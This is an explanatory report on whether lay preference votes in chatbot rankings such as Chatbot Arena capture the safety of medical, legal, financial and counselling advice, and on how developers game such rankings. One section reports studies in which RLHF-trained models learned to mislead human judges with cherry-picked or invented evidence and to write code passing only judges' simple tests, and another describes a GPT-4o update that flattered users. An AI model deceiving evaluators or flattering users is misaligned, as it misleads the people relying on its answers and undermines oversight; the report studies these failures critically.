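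| Lay people's judgment | High-accuracy AI answers | Low-accuracy AI answers | Doctors' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the answer valid | 95% | 87% | 81% |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Completeness and satisfaction (1–5) | 4.03 | 3.77 | 3.55 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 4.00 | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants rated the low-accuracy answers about as highly as the doctors' answers. They rated the high-accuracy ones significantly above the doctors' on every measure except willingness to follow the advice.

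This is weaker evidence of misplaced trust than the study's title suggests. An answer counted as low accuracy even if one doctor called it accurate and the other three said "maybe". These four doctors also knew the answers came from an AI, and Shekar and colleagues found that this knowledge lowered doctors' ratings. Six other doctors, who didn't know the source, found no significant difference in accuracy between GPT-3's answers and those on HealthTap. Lay people also found the HealthTap answers harder to understand, which may explain some of their lower ratings.

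The gap between high-accuracy and low-accuracy AI answers matters more for a ranking of language models. Lay people trusted the high-accuracy answers only 0.20 points more. Given how much individual ratings varied, a high-accuracy answer would get a higher trust rating than a low-accuracy one only about 56 percent of the time, counting ties as half. If votes followed these ratings, a model that was always accurate would lead one that never was by about 40 points in the ranking. This is a rough estimate, partly because the two groups of answers were to different questions.

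A small study of newer models supports the same conclusion. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) had five doctors and ten lay people rate answers from ChatGPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 30 questions from r/AskDocs. The doctors' ratings differed clearly between models, with ChatGPT rated best for accuracy and lowest for potential harm. The lay people gave all three similarly high ratings.

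However, the doctors judged qualities such as accuracy and harm, while the lay people judged trustworthiness, ease of understanding and how easily they could act on the advice. The ratings still agreed in part, as lay people put more trust in the Gemini answers that doctors considered more accurate. For ChatGPT, they found the more accurate and complete answers harder to understand. There were only ten lay raters, with an average age of about 25, so the results are not enough to establish how the wider public would rank the models.

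### Law

In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) tested people's willingness to act on legal advice. They wrote 18 cases about UK traffic, planning and property law, and got one answer to each from a lawyer and one from GPT-4o. Each participant saw nine answers of each kind and rated from 1 to 9 how far they agreed that they would feel confident acting on the advice.

| Experiment | Participants | GPT-4o's advice | Lawyers' advice |
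|---|---|---|---|
| First, author hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, author named | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 (no significant difference) |
| Second, author hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

Length can't explain this preference, because the lawyers' answers averaged 170 words and GPT-4o's only 124. GPT-4o's text was harder to read on a standard measure, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that people may mistake complexity for quality. In a third experiment, 110 people guessed whether a lawyer or GPT-4o had written each answer and did only slightly better than chance.

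Nobody checked whether the advice was correct, so the preference may have been justified. One of the published examples shows what a lay reader could miss. A homeowner asked about a fence after the council had refused permission for a metal one and insisted on plain timber. GPT-4o advised complying. The lawyer said that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, and that restrictions on its material or colour apply only in special cases, such as listed buildings. If the lawyer is right, a homeowner who follows GPT-4o's advice may give up a fence that the law allows without ever finding out.

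Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied 153 Reddit accounts of using AI legal advice and 5,341 reactions from other users. Most accounts don't mention checking the advice, though a minority describe comparing several models' answers or asking a forum to review it. Owens and colleagues take the omission as a sign that people relied on the advice because it sounded like a lawyer's and reassured them. That may be too strong, since people can check advice without writing about it. The study covers reported behaviour and can't show which of two answers people would choose.

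Many people cannot get a second opinion from a lawyer. Owens and colleagues cite an estimate that low-income Americans get no help, or too little, with 92 percent of their civil legal problems. Escher (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, tested 23 chatbots released since 2023 and found that newer ones do more of the work that courts reserve for lawyers and less often recommend consulting a lawyer when the stakes are high.

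### Finance

*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) compared people's opinions of a chatbot adviser with how well they chose investments after talking to it. The researchers recruited 64 people at a university and analysed data from 60. Each participant played an investor with particular needs, discussed four stocks with a chatbot running on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, and then ranked the stocks. The researchers measured the correlation between this ranking and a financial expert's.

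In one experiment, 31 people used both an extroverted and a conscientious adviser. After talking to the extroverted one, their rankings matched the expert's less closely (0.12 against 0.26), but they were more willing to use it again (5.46 out of 7 against 4.89). The extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to overlook serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one gave a more balanced account.

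Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that people can come to trust the adviser that gives worse advice. The preference for the extroverted adviser is statistically significant, but the difference in the quality of their advice may be due to chance. With only four stocks, random rankings produce correlations with a standard deviation of 0.58. For 31 people, the difference between the two advisers therefore has a standard error of about 0.15, slightly more than the difference itself.

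Another experiment in the study gives better evidence that people overlook quality. It compared an adviser that tailored its advice to the investor with one that didn't. When the tailored adviser had understood the investor's needs, people's stock rankings correlated much more strongly with the expert's (0.48, against 0.11 with the general adviser). Yet their trust in the adviser's competence hardly changed (5.86, against 5.81). Satisfaction rose from 5.43 to 5.81, just short of statistical significance, so a larger study might find that people notice some of the improvement. When the adviser had misunderstood the investor, the correlation was −0.23, so people tended to favour the less suitable stocks.

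Kapadia and colleagues tested the effect of style by writing advice on eight financial decisions in the style of an AI assistant, a certified financial planner and an online community. For each decision, they kept the recommendation, facts, figures and core reasoning the same. Each of the 285 US adults rated four pieces of advice, then ranked all three styles for a new decision. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) describes an experiment of the same size and design, and lists misleadingness and the risk of financial harm among the ten things people rated.

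Style affected how safe the advice seemed, although every version recommended the same decision. People most often preferred the planner's style, even when no label named the source. This ranking task is the closest of these studies to a pairwise vote, and it shows that wording alone can decide a preference. Because the recommendation never varied, the task doesn't measure how often people would choose worse advice written in a style they prefer. The participants were also fairly knowledgeable, averaging 2.66 out of 3 on a short financial literacy test.

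### Counselling

In counselling, lay people and professionals can agree. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (Wang, Keedy and colleagues, 2025), 150 US adults and 23 licensed therapists rated answers to questions from Counsel Chat, a public forum where therapists reply. Each person rated a therapist's answer and a chatbot's answer to three questions, without knowing which was which. Both groups rated the chatbots' answers higher for clarity, support and respect, and liked them better overall. The therapists also considered them more professionally acceptable. The lay results were very clear statistically, but only 3 of the 18 comparisons among therapists were significant after correcting for the number of tests.

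The chatbots hedged more than the therapists did, so the dislike of hedging found in general experiments doesn't always decide people's preferences. But the researchers had first checked every answer for harmful content, so the agreement between lay people and therapists was measured only on answers that had passed, whereas voters on a public site judge answers that haven't been screened this way.

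People who prefer a chatbot's answer in a blind vote may still rather consult a professional. In the same study, 76 percent of the lay participants said they would rather take a mental health question to a human therapist than to a chatbot. A British survey, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), found that people generally trusted language models less than experts, online search, and friends and family.

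*CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2025) provides the safety ratings that Wang and colleagues' study lacks, but only from professionals. One hundred mental health practitioners rated answers to 100 questions from the same forum, without knowing who had written them. The practitioners also flagged medical advice that only a licensed professional should give.

| Source of answers | Overall quality (1–5) | Flagged for medical advice | Factual consistency (1–4) | Toxicity (1–5, lower is better) |
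|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 4.29 | 14% | 3.70 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 7% | 3.53 | 1.78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26 | 8% | 3.52 | 1.64 |
| Therapists on the forum | 2.60 | 17% | 2.92 | 2.56 |

A ranking by overall quality would put Llama 3.3 well ahead of GPT-4, although professionals flagged Llama's answers twice as often. But Llama's answers also had the best ratings for factual consistency and toxicity, so calling it simply the less safe model would be misleading. Some flags were for suggesting mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy, which is much less dangerous than naming a drug. The forum's therapists are licensed, so they may have been entitled to give some of the advice flagged in their answers.

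The forum's upvotes are a rare case in which experts later checked a popular choice. Li and colleagues had selected the therapist's answer with the most upvotes for each question, and experts gave these answers the lowest ratings and the most flags. However, voters compared only therapists' answers with one another, so they may still have picked the best one available.

Li and colleagues also had practitioners write 120 questions designed to provoke particular mistakes. GPT-5 rarely sounded judgmental or apathetic, but it recommended specific medication in 47 percent of its answers to questions meant to provoke this, while no other model did so in more than 10 percent. The 47 percent figure is imprecise because there were only about 20 questions for each kind of mistake. Still, a distressed user can easily recognise a cold tone but may welcome a recommendation for a specific drug.

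Other expert ratings are more reassuring. In *Assessing the Quality of Mental Health Support in LLM Responses* (2026), experts rated 4,500 answers from nine models, and the best models averaged more than 4.8 out of 5 for safety. High averages don't show how models handle rare emergencies. The same study cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 percent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people.

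### When errors show and whether people can undo the harm

Voters usually choose within minutes, but most serious errors in professional advice take longer to appear. The table gives typical cases, though questions within one field can differ as much as the fields do.

| Field | When an error shows | What a lay person can check | Whether harm is reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Within minutes for an allergic reaction, after years for a missed cancer | A dose against the packet leaflet, but rarely a diagnosis | A rash usually heals, but organ damage may be permanent |
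| Law | Often when a court or opponent responds, months later | Whether a statute exists, but rarely how it applies | People can correct a letter, but often not a missed deadline |
| Finance | Often after years | Fees and interest rates, but not future returns | People can cancel some purchases, but rarely recover losses |
| Counselling | Gradually, and sometimes never | Whether the answer feels supportive, but not whether it will help | People can drop an unhelpful exercise, but a crisis can end in death |

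Waiting for the outcome would make some votes better informed, especially in medicine, where a treatment may quickly fail. It would help less in finance, where a reckless investment can make money, and in law, where a good argument can fail before an unsympathetic judge. In counselling, feeling understood is part of the benefit, and lay people can judge that better than anyone else. But they may also feel better after reassurance that delays the treatment they need.

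People seem to take these differences into account. Kapadia and colleagues used financial decisions that varied in their stakes, their uncertainty and how easily someone could verify the advice, and participants' judgments of risk and safety varied with these factors. The experiment couldn't test whether people also get better at rejecting bad advice when more depends on it. None of these studies ran the same test in all four fields, so they don't show where lay votes are least reliable.

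Lay people can say whether they understood an explanation of a contract or a treatment, so their votes are useful for measuring clarity. But like the patient on warfarin, they will seldom notice that a warning is missing.

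## What happens when developers optimise for votes

A voter who overlooks a missing warning affects only one battle, but the oversight can reach everyone who uses a model if its developer relies on such votes to choose which version to release or to train the next one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control. Chatbot Arena is under that kind of pressure because developers want to advertise a high rank.

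### Picking the luckiest version

A developer that has nearly finished a model usually has several candidate versions that differ slightly in their training. Chatbot Arena lets the developer test these versions under codenames and see how each one scores. The developer can then release one version and withdraw the others, whose scores stay private.

Suppose 27 candidates are equally good. Their scores still differ by chance because each depends on a limited sample of votes. The highest score will be about two standard errors above the average. With a standard error of 5 points (a 95 percent margin of about 10), the winner's score is about 10 points too high. The last column of the table uses a standard error of 11 points, which is roughly that of a model with 1,000 votes, the minimum for inclusion in the ranking.

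| Equally good versions tested | Expected lead of the best over the average, in standard errors | Points, if the standard error is 5 | Points, if it is 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 8 | 17 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 10 | 22 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 11 | 25 |

Ten extra points would have moved the tenth model in the November 2026 ranking up to fifth. But this advantage shrinks as new votes arrive. If the score combines 3,000 votes from the private test with 3,000 cast after the release, half the advantage remains. After 27,000 new votes, a tenth remains.

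If the candidates truly differ, most of the winner's lead is real and remains after new votes, and the developer has found the version that best suits these voters. Suppose the candidates' true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the standard error is still 5. The best of 27 will score about 31.5 points above the average, of which 28.5 points are real and 3 are luck.

That version may be no better in other ways. If the votes are unrelated to safety, the winner will on average be as safe as the other candidates. If voters slightly prefer less safe versions, the winner will be less safe on average. Suppose the candidates give harmful answers to an average of 10 percent of medical questions, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, and this failure rate has a correlation of 0.2 with their true scores. The winner's expected failure rate is then about 10.8 percent.

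### Private tests and withdrawn scores

Singh and colleagues collected a sample of battles from January to March 2025 and counted each company's private versions. Meta had 27, all shortly before it released its Llama 4 models, and Google had 10. Meta had another 16 in the site's separate ranking for questions about images. They found none from academic labs. They couldn't see the private scores, so they don't know whether either company released its highest-scoring version.

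"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes private testing as an unstated policy that favoured a few companies. Arena replied that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any developer could submit as many versions as the site had room for. In 2025 it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, which employs several of the researchers. That was two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI, but some of the nine were part of the study's own experiments. Arena also promised to state explicitly in a future policy that developers may test several versions, which suggests that the existing policy had not made this clear.

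The two sides also disagree about how much private testing helps. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain and reported about 100 points for 10 versions in one passage but about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Under the same assumptions, testing more versions can't produce a smaller gain. The first figure implies that true and random differences between versions have a combined standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second implies about 27. Arena objected that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily, and the inconsistency supports the objection.

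Arena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. That matches the table above for a standard error of 5, but the estimate covers only gains from luck. Arena argues that any larger gain must come from real improvements, and that a good test should help developers find their best models. This is reasonable if "best" means the version that the site's users prefer. A hospital would want to know which version gave the fewest dangerous answers, and the private test doesn't measure that.

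In a real experiment, Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a small Cohere model, without telling the site that they were the same. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. Arena replied that the two confidence intervals overlapped, so the scores were consistent with equal strength. Arena is right, since two identical models' scores, each with a standard error of 11, should differ by about 12 points on average. But this doesn't answer the complaint, because a developer who can publish the higher score and withdraw the lower one benefits from the random variation.

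Two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B scored 1097 and 1059, and nine models ranked between them. Both had looked like strong candidates in Cohere's own tests. The 38-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of error of about 34 points, so it is probably not all due to chance.

### Unequal access to votes and prompts

Developers also get data from each battle, because a company that runs its own model sees every request the site sends it. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2 percent of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4 percent. Another 29.7 percent went to 83 models whose weights anyone can download, and 8.9 percent to 41 fully open-source models.

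Arena disputed an estimate that open models received 8.8 percent of the data, and put their share at 40.9 percent. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, since the study's two open categories add up to 38.6 percent. Still, two companies received about as much data as all these open models together. Arena said that it shows the best models more often to improve users' experience, and that the largest companies often have several of them.

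Old Chatbot Arena prompts help to predict new ones. Of the prompts that Singh and colleagues received in December 2024, 7.3 percent appeared again word for word in January. To see what a developer could gain from this data, they trained three copies of a small Cohere model, each with a different share of it in the training mix. They then compared these models with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Chatbot Arena prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge.

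| Share of training data from Chatbot Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while knowledge stayed about the same or fell slightly. Arena objected that no human had voted in this test, so the result doesn't show that a model would gain as much on the site. This matters because model judges respond strongly to style. The copies trained on the site's data may also have learned to answer open-ended requests better, which a multiple-choice test wouldn't measure. The experiment does show that developers can make large gains on this kind of prompt without improving a model's general knowledge.

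Developers can gather this data only while their models remain on the site. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the site's code listed only 47 as retired. The share was modestly higher for open models, at 88 to 89 percent, than for proprietary ones, at 80 percent. In a simulation with four models, removing one halfway through, while the mix of tasks was changing, altered the ranking.

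Several of the researchers disclose that they had submitted Cohere models to the site and began the study after one seemed to appear in too few battles. Much of their evidence, such as the number of private versions, doesn't depend on whether that model was treated fairly.

### The Llama 4 episode

On 5 April 2025, Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) introduced Llama 4 Maverick, a model that anyone could download. The announcement advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version" of the model. That version ranked second, according to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*, but people who downloaded Maverick got a different model.

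Three days later, LMArena said in a statement, reproduced in Willison (2025), that Meta "should have made it clearer" that the experimental version was customised to optimise for human preference, and that Meta had not interpreted the site's policy as LMArena expected. It also published more than 2,000 battles. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the experimental model's answers in these battles as consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. Length and formatting probably helped more than the emoticons, since LMArena found that month that emoji had almost no effect once it controlled for length and formatting.

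LMArena also added the downloadable version to the site. It ranked about 32nd, according to a social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Luck is unlikely to explain a fall of thirty places, because picking the best of 27 equally good versions adds only about 10 to 20 points. The customisation probably explains most of the fall.

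Meta responded that it experiments with many versions of its models. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that Meta had labelled the model as optimised for conversation. In an interview reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, said that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different tests.

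### The rules since then

Under Arena's policy in force in October 2026, a developer can have a model ranked before its full public release only if the developer confirms in writing that the tested version is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the release version. These rules deal with the main problem in the Llama 4 episode. Arena also gives some models clearer names. In December 2025, for example, it renamed xAI's grok-4-fast to grok-4-fast-chat to show which version people were judging.

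The company has done less about selection. According to Arena, since September 2025 a model tested under a codename has carried a "preliminary" label until it collects enough new votes after its release. This goes further than the company's first proposal, which covered only developers testing more than ten versions at once. But the policy doesn't state how many votes are enough. The label also helps only with scores inflated by luck, because a version chosen for suiting voters will keep its advantage after the label is removed.

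Developers may still test several versions, see the results privately and withdraw a version during testing. Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every private score and to limit each developer to, for example, three versions at a time. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison (2025) wanted a footnote showing how many versions a leading model's developer had tried and their scores. The October policy requires none of this, so readers can't tell whether a new model in first place was the developer's only candidate or the best of thirty.

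Developers can also change a model's answers without retraining it. The April version of Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), let them choose a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. Such a prompt could ask for longer answers or a warmer tone. The October version no longer mentions this option.

To guard against dishonest votes, the site limits repeated prompts and abnormal voters, and removes conversations in which users try to find out a model's identity.

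### When votes become a training goal

Developers can also use votes directly to train a model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer first trains a reward model on pairwise votes. The reward model usually uses the Bradley-Terry formula, as the ranking does, but scores individual answers instead of language models. Because it calculates scores from the text, it can also score answers that nobody has voted on. The language model then generates many answers, and further training makes high-scoring answers more common. Meta also trained Llama 4 with direct preference optimisation, which uses preferences without a separate reward model but typically assumes the same formula.

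A bias in the votes therefore becomes part of the training goal. In the earlier example, a well-written answer with a serious mistake wins half the votes against a correct answer if one voter in five notices the mistake. The reward model then gives both answers the same score, so training does not discourage the mistake. If only one voter in ten notices it, the wrong answer wins 55 percent of the votes and gets a reward 0.2 higher, so training makes the mistake more likely.

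Voters' preference for answers that agree with them can enter the reward in the same way. In a ranking, a reward gap of 0.2 amounts to about 35 points, and a reader who knows about the bias can allow for it. But a model trained on that reward gives the more popular kind of answer to everyone, including people who have never heard of the ranking.

### Does training on votes make errors harder to spot?

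*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model this way made people worse at judging it. In the first task, a small model answered two-option questions about long passages and argued for its choices. One version learned from a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and another from a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar arguments.

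The judges were 35 experienced readers, who had the passage and three minutes for each question. In the second task, a model wrote short programs, and ten students of computing or electronics had ten minutes to test each one. The model earned a reward when its program passed two simple tests, which imitated how the students usually checked programs.

| Task and source of the reward | Judges' error rate before training | Judges' error rate after training | Change in wrong outputs that judges accepted |
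|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Questions, judgments of similar arguments | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

The trained models were hardly more correct than before, but judges approved their outputs 6 to 14 percentage points more often. With the second reward model, judges did worse than chance. The models had learned to defend wrong answers with cherry-picked or invented evidence, and to write programs that passed the judges' simple tests but failed harder ones.

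These results may reflect a faulty training setup more than ordinary RLHF. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, inspected the code and found that it cut passages averaging about 5,000 tokens to the first 482. The model usually didn't have enough text to determine the right answer, and the reward models received none of the passage. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, to about 98 percent of the questions. It could increase its reward only by making its argument sound better.

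They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a language model that could read longer texts and had it reason before answering. With the reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, correctness now rose along with the reward. When they withheld the missing text again, accuracy was much lower, but it still didn't fall as the reward rose. Part of the original problem may therefore have come from using the older model or from not having it reason first. They tried this in only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the tests with human judges.

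Wen and colleagues replied that many training systems cut off long texts, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitated people who have no time to check. The second point is somewhat persuasive for professional advice, because a patient voting on an answer about warfarin usually has no reference book open. But the language model in the experiment also lacked the facts, while a current model's training data probably covered the danger of bleeding. The experiment shows that training can make wrong answers more convincing when neither the language model nor the reward model has access to the evidence, but not how often this happens in commercial training.

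### The GPT-4o update

An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, is better evidence that the problem can affect a real product. OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025, and it made the model flatter users and support their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began withdrawing it three days later.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Because several things changed at once, the account doesn't show how much of the problem came from the ratings. Users also rated single answers rather than choosing between two, although both methods reward whatever pleases the user at the time.

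Before release, OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific release test for flattery and went ahead. Users' approval had helped to shape the update, so it was a poor way to find its faults.

### Do developers still aim for votes?

The public evidence from 2026 is mostly indirect. Arena's policy states that it shares conversation data with developers whose unreleased models it tests, to help them improve those models. LMArena's earlier *Chatbot Arena Policy* offered them samples of up to 20 percent of the votes. Access to such data makes it easier to train a model to suit the preferences of the site's users, but doesn't show that a developer did so.

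The site's changelog lists five dated versions of "amazon-nova-experimental-chat" between October 2025 and March 2026. Amazon may have been adjusting its chat model to the votes every month or two, or it may have been releasing ordinary improvements, and it did at least label the model experimental.

Chatbots made large gains between the two rounds of RSI Arena, which shows that optimising for votes can work quickly. However, one of the chatbots that rose also became much more willing to help with harmful requests. Commercial developers have goals besides winning votes and run their own safety tests, so they could catch such a change before release.

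### Arena's income from the companies it ranks

Arena started selling detailed evaluations to AI developers and other businesses in September 2025, and its revenue more than tripled between that December and June 2026, according to Constantin. Because its customers include AI developers, many of them want a high place in its ranking. Arena's income depends on how much they use the service, so it may earn more when they test more versions. A strict limit on private testing would make the ranking fairer but could cost Arena money.

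Arena responds that its rules are the same for everyone. Before it began selling evaluations, LMArena said that it ranked only publicly released models and treated all models alike. Some of its practices make it hard to sell a better rank outright. Voters don't see the models' names, the code that calculates the scores is public, and once testing of a public model begins, the developer can't stop it or keep the result secret.

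The company still decides how often each model appears, when to retire it and which votes to exclude. Singh and colleagues' data predate the paid service, so those sales can't have caused the inequalities they found. The data do show that large developers can gain an advantage without anyone paying for a higher score. Outsiders could check for favouritism much more easily if Arena published which developers are customers, how many versions each one tested and all the votes behind the ranking.

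## Ways of ranking that keep safety separate from preference

Stricter rules on private testing would make Chatbot Arena's ranking fairer, but each vote would still record only which answer someone liked better. Several other methods separate safety from preference. The mildest only narrow the subject or change who votes, while others replace votes with ratings or records of what a model did.

### Rankings for a single field

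In November 2025 Arena introduced separate rankings for expert-level prompts and for occupations, including medicine and law. Each ranking uses only the votes on prompts of its kind, so votes on coding prompts don't raise a model's medical ranking. The company later reported that expert prompts separate the leading models well. Anthropic's Claude ranked first in both law and medicine when TechCrunch discussed these rankings in *The leaderboard "you can't game," funded by the companies it ranks*.

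The medical table includes votes based on the prompt, regardless of who cast them. A patient's vote on a warfarin question counts as much as a cardiologist's, and a patient's prompt can look like an expert's if it includes a pasted scan report. Voters are also still asked which answer they prefer, so a vote for a friendly but dangerous answer counts as a win.

Tables for narrow categories also have far fewer votes. Medical queries made up 0.4 percent of the site's early data. At that share, only about 17 of Gemini 4 Carbon's 4,255 votes in November 2026 would have been medical, which gives a margin of error of about 165 points. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 4,600 medical votes, which would require more than a million votes in total on that one model. The medical category probably covers a larger share of prompts now, but it will still take a long time to get a reliable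 medical score for a new model.

MedArena and MOOVE let only clinicians vote. This makes votes even scarcer and doesn't separate safety from the other reasons for a vote, which is how two models on MOOVE could be nearly level despite very different failure rates.

### A separate vote on each criterion

A site can also keep the pairwise vote and ask more than one question. In 2022 Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described an early version of this approach in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In some conversations, crowd workers asked for help and chose the more helpful of two answers. In others, they tried to provoke the model into saying something harmful and chose the more harmful answer.

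The data recorded which question each worker had answered, so later researchers could train separate reward models on the two kinds of vote. But workers judged each pair of answers on only one of the two questions, so researchers can't tell from the data how often the more helpful answer to a request was also the more harmful one.

In 2023, Google researchers tested Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model, by having doctors compare its answers to 1,066 consumer health questions with answers written by other doctors. They judged each pair on nine points, including agreement with medical consensus, missing information and likelihood of harm. The model did better on eight of them, but the doctors' answers were better at avoiding inaccurate or irrelevant information. A single overall vote would probably have favored the model and hidden this weakness.

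Nine comparisons take longer than one, and a rater who already prefers an answer may favour it on every point. The results are also relative, so when both answers are dangerous, one can still win the comparison on harm.

### Letting software vote on the facts

In July 2026 Arena added an option that works like a separate vote on accuracy, with software as the voter. It takes a random sample of battles and splits each answer into claims that someone could check on the web. Search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true, and the software averages these probabilities for each answer. If the averages are t_A and t_B, the result of the battle is

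result for A = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t_A − t_B) / T))

where T is a constant that makes these results vary about as much as human votes do. Equal averages give 0.5, which is a tie, and a larger gap gives a result closer to 0 or 1.

The ranking then fits one set of scores to both kinds of result:

total misfit = (1 − w) × misfit to the human votes + w × misfit to the fact checks

The default weight w is 25 percent. Suppose model A wins 60 percent of the votes against model B but averages 0.4 in the fact checks. If these are the only two models, A's fitted win rate is 0.75 × 0.6 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 55 percent, and its lead falls from 70 points to 35.

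Arena says that this weight makes it essentially impossible for an inaccurate model to come first. That is probably true at the top of the current table, because the votes there are close. A model that wins 53.7 percent of the votes against its nearest rival, the rate expected for first place against tenth in November, loses its lead if its average in the fact checks is below 0.39. With 60 percent of the votes, it would keep its lead unless that average fell below 0.2.

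When accuracy was given more weight, the scores of OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok models rose or stayed about the same, while those of Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's muse-spark-1.1 and Baidu's ernie-5.1 dropped sharply. Claims about law and government were the least accurate, but accuracy differed only slightly between fields.

The fact check measures accuracy, which is only part of safety. In the ordinary text ranking, answers contained about five checkable claims on average, and 87 percent of all claims were true. If errors occurred independently, about half of answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim. Errors probably cluster in bad answers, so the real share should be lower, but many answers could still contain one. The average also gives a wrong date the same weight as a wrong dose.

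The fact check doesn't count omissions. A reply that suggests ibuprofen to the patient on warfarin isn't penalized for leaving out the danger if its only claim is that ibuprofen relieves back pain, which is true. An answer with no checkable claims can't lose the fact check, because it ties with a rival whose claims are mostly true and beats one whose claims are mostly false. Arena relies on the human votes to keep models that avoid making claims from ranking high.

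### Reversing votes that conflict with safety ratings

Elhassan and colleagues used MOOVE's ratings to adjust the votes. They reversed a vote when the clinician had preferred one answer but rated the other higher on harmlessness or accuracy, then refitted the Bradley-Terry model. They report that several cautious models rose and some persuasive but clinically weaker ones fell, but warn that the result is not a definitive safety ranking.

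Clinicians seldom preferred an answer that they had rated lower on harmlessness or accuracy, so the rule could have reversed only between 4 and about 6 percent of the votes with ratings for both answers. If a model wins 55 percent of its votes and reversals reduce that to 50 percent, its score falls by 0.20 in log-odds. That is more than the 0.09 gap between GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two most preferred models, but only about half of the 0.41 gap between GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-Chat in third place. Most of the changes in order were therefore probably between models that were already close.

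Reversing a vote also discards the clinician's reason for casting it. A clinician might give one answer +2 for accuracy and the other +1, yet prefer the second because it tells the patient when to go to hospital. Under the rule, the first answer wins. A one-point gap in accuracy outweighs any difference in completeness, clarity or clinical reasoning, and counts as much as a four-point gap.

The rule breaks down when the two safety criteria disagree. Suppose a clinician gives these ratings:

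| Criterion | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | +2 | −1 |
| Accuracy | 0 | +1 |

Suppose answer A is more harmless and answer B is more accurate. The rule reverses a clinician's vote for A because B is more accurate, and it reverses a vote for B because A is more harmless. The answer the clinician rejects therefore wins, so a clinician who sensibly chooses the harmless answer helps the harmful one. Elhassan and colleagues don't report how often this happened. Giving harmlessness priority over accuracy would prevent it.

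A gentler rule would reverse a vote only when the preferred answer had failed (a rating of −1 or lower) and the other had not. Conflicting votes could also be counted as partial wins, much as Arena's fact check does. But no rule of this kind helps when the clinician gives both answers −2 for harmlessness, because the ratings then don't conflict with the vote.

### Rating each answer on its own

HealthBench, a test that OpenAI released in May 2025, scores replies against written criteria instead of using votes. It contains 5,000 health conversations, for which 262 doctors wrote more than 48,000 criteria. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. A language model checks which criteria a reply meets, and the reply's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible.

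An invented set of criteria for the question about back pain and warfarin shows how this works.

| Criterion | Points | Reply 1 | Reply 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding | +10 | Yes | No |
| Suggests paracetamol and states a daily limit | +6 | No | Yes |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | +5 | No | Yes |
| Explains how to keep moving safely | +4 | No | Yes |
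| Recommends ibuprofen | −9 | No | Yes |
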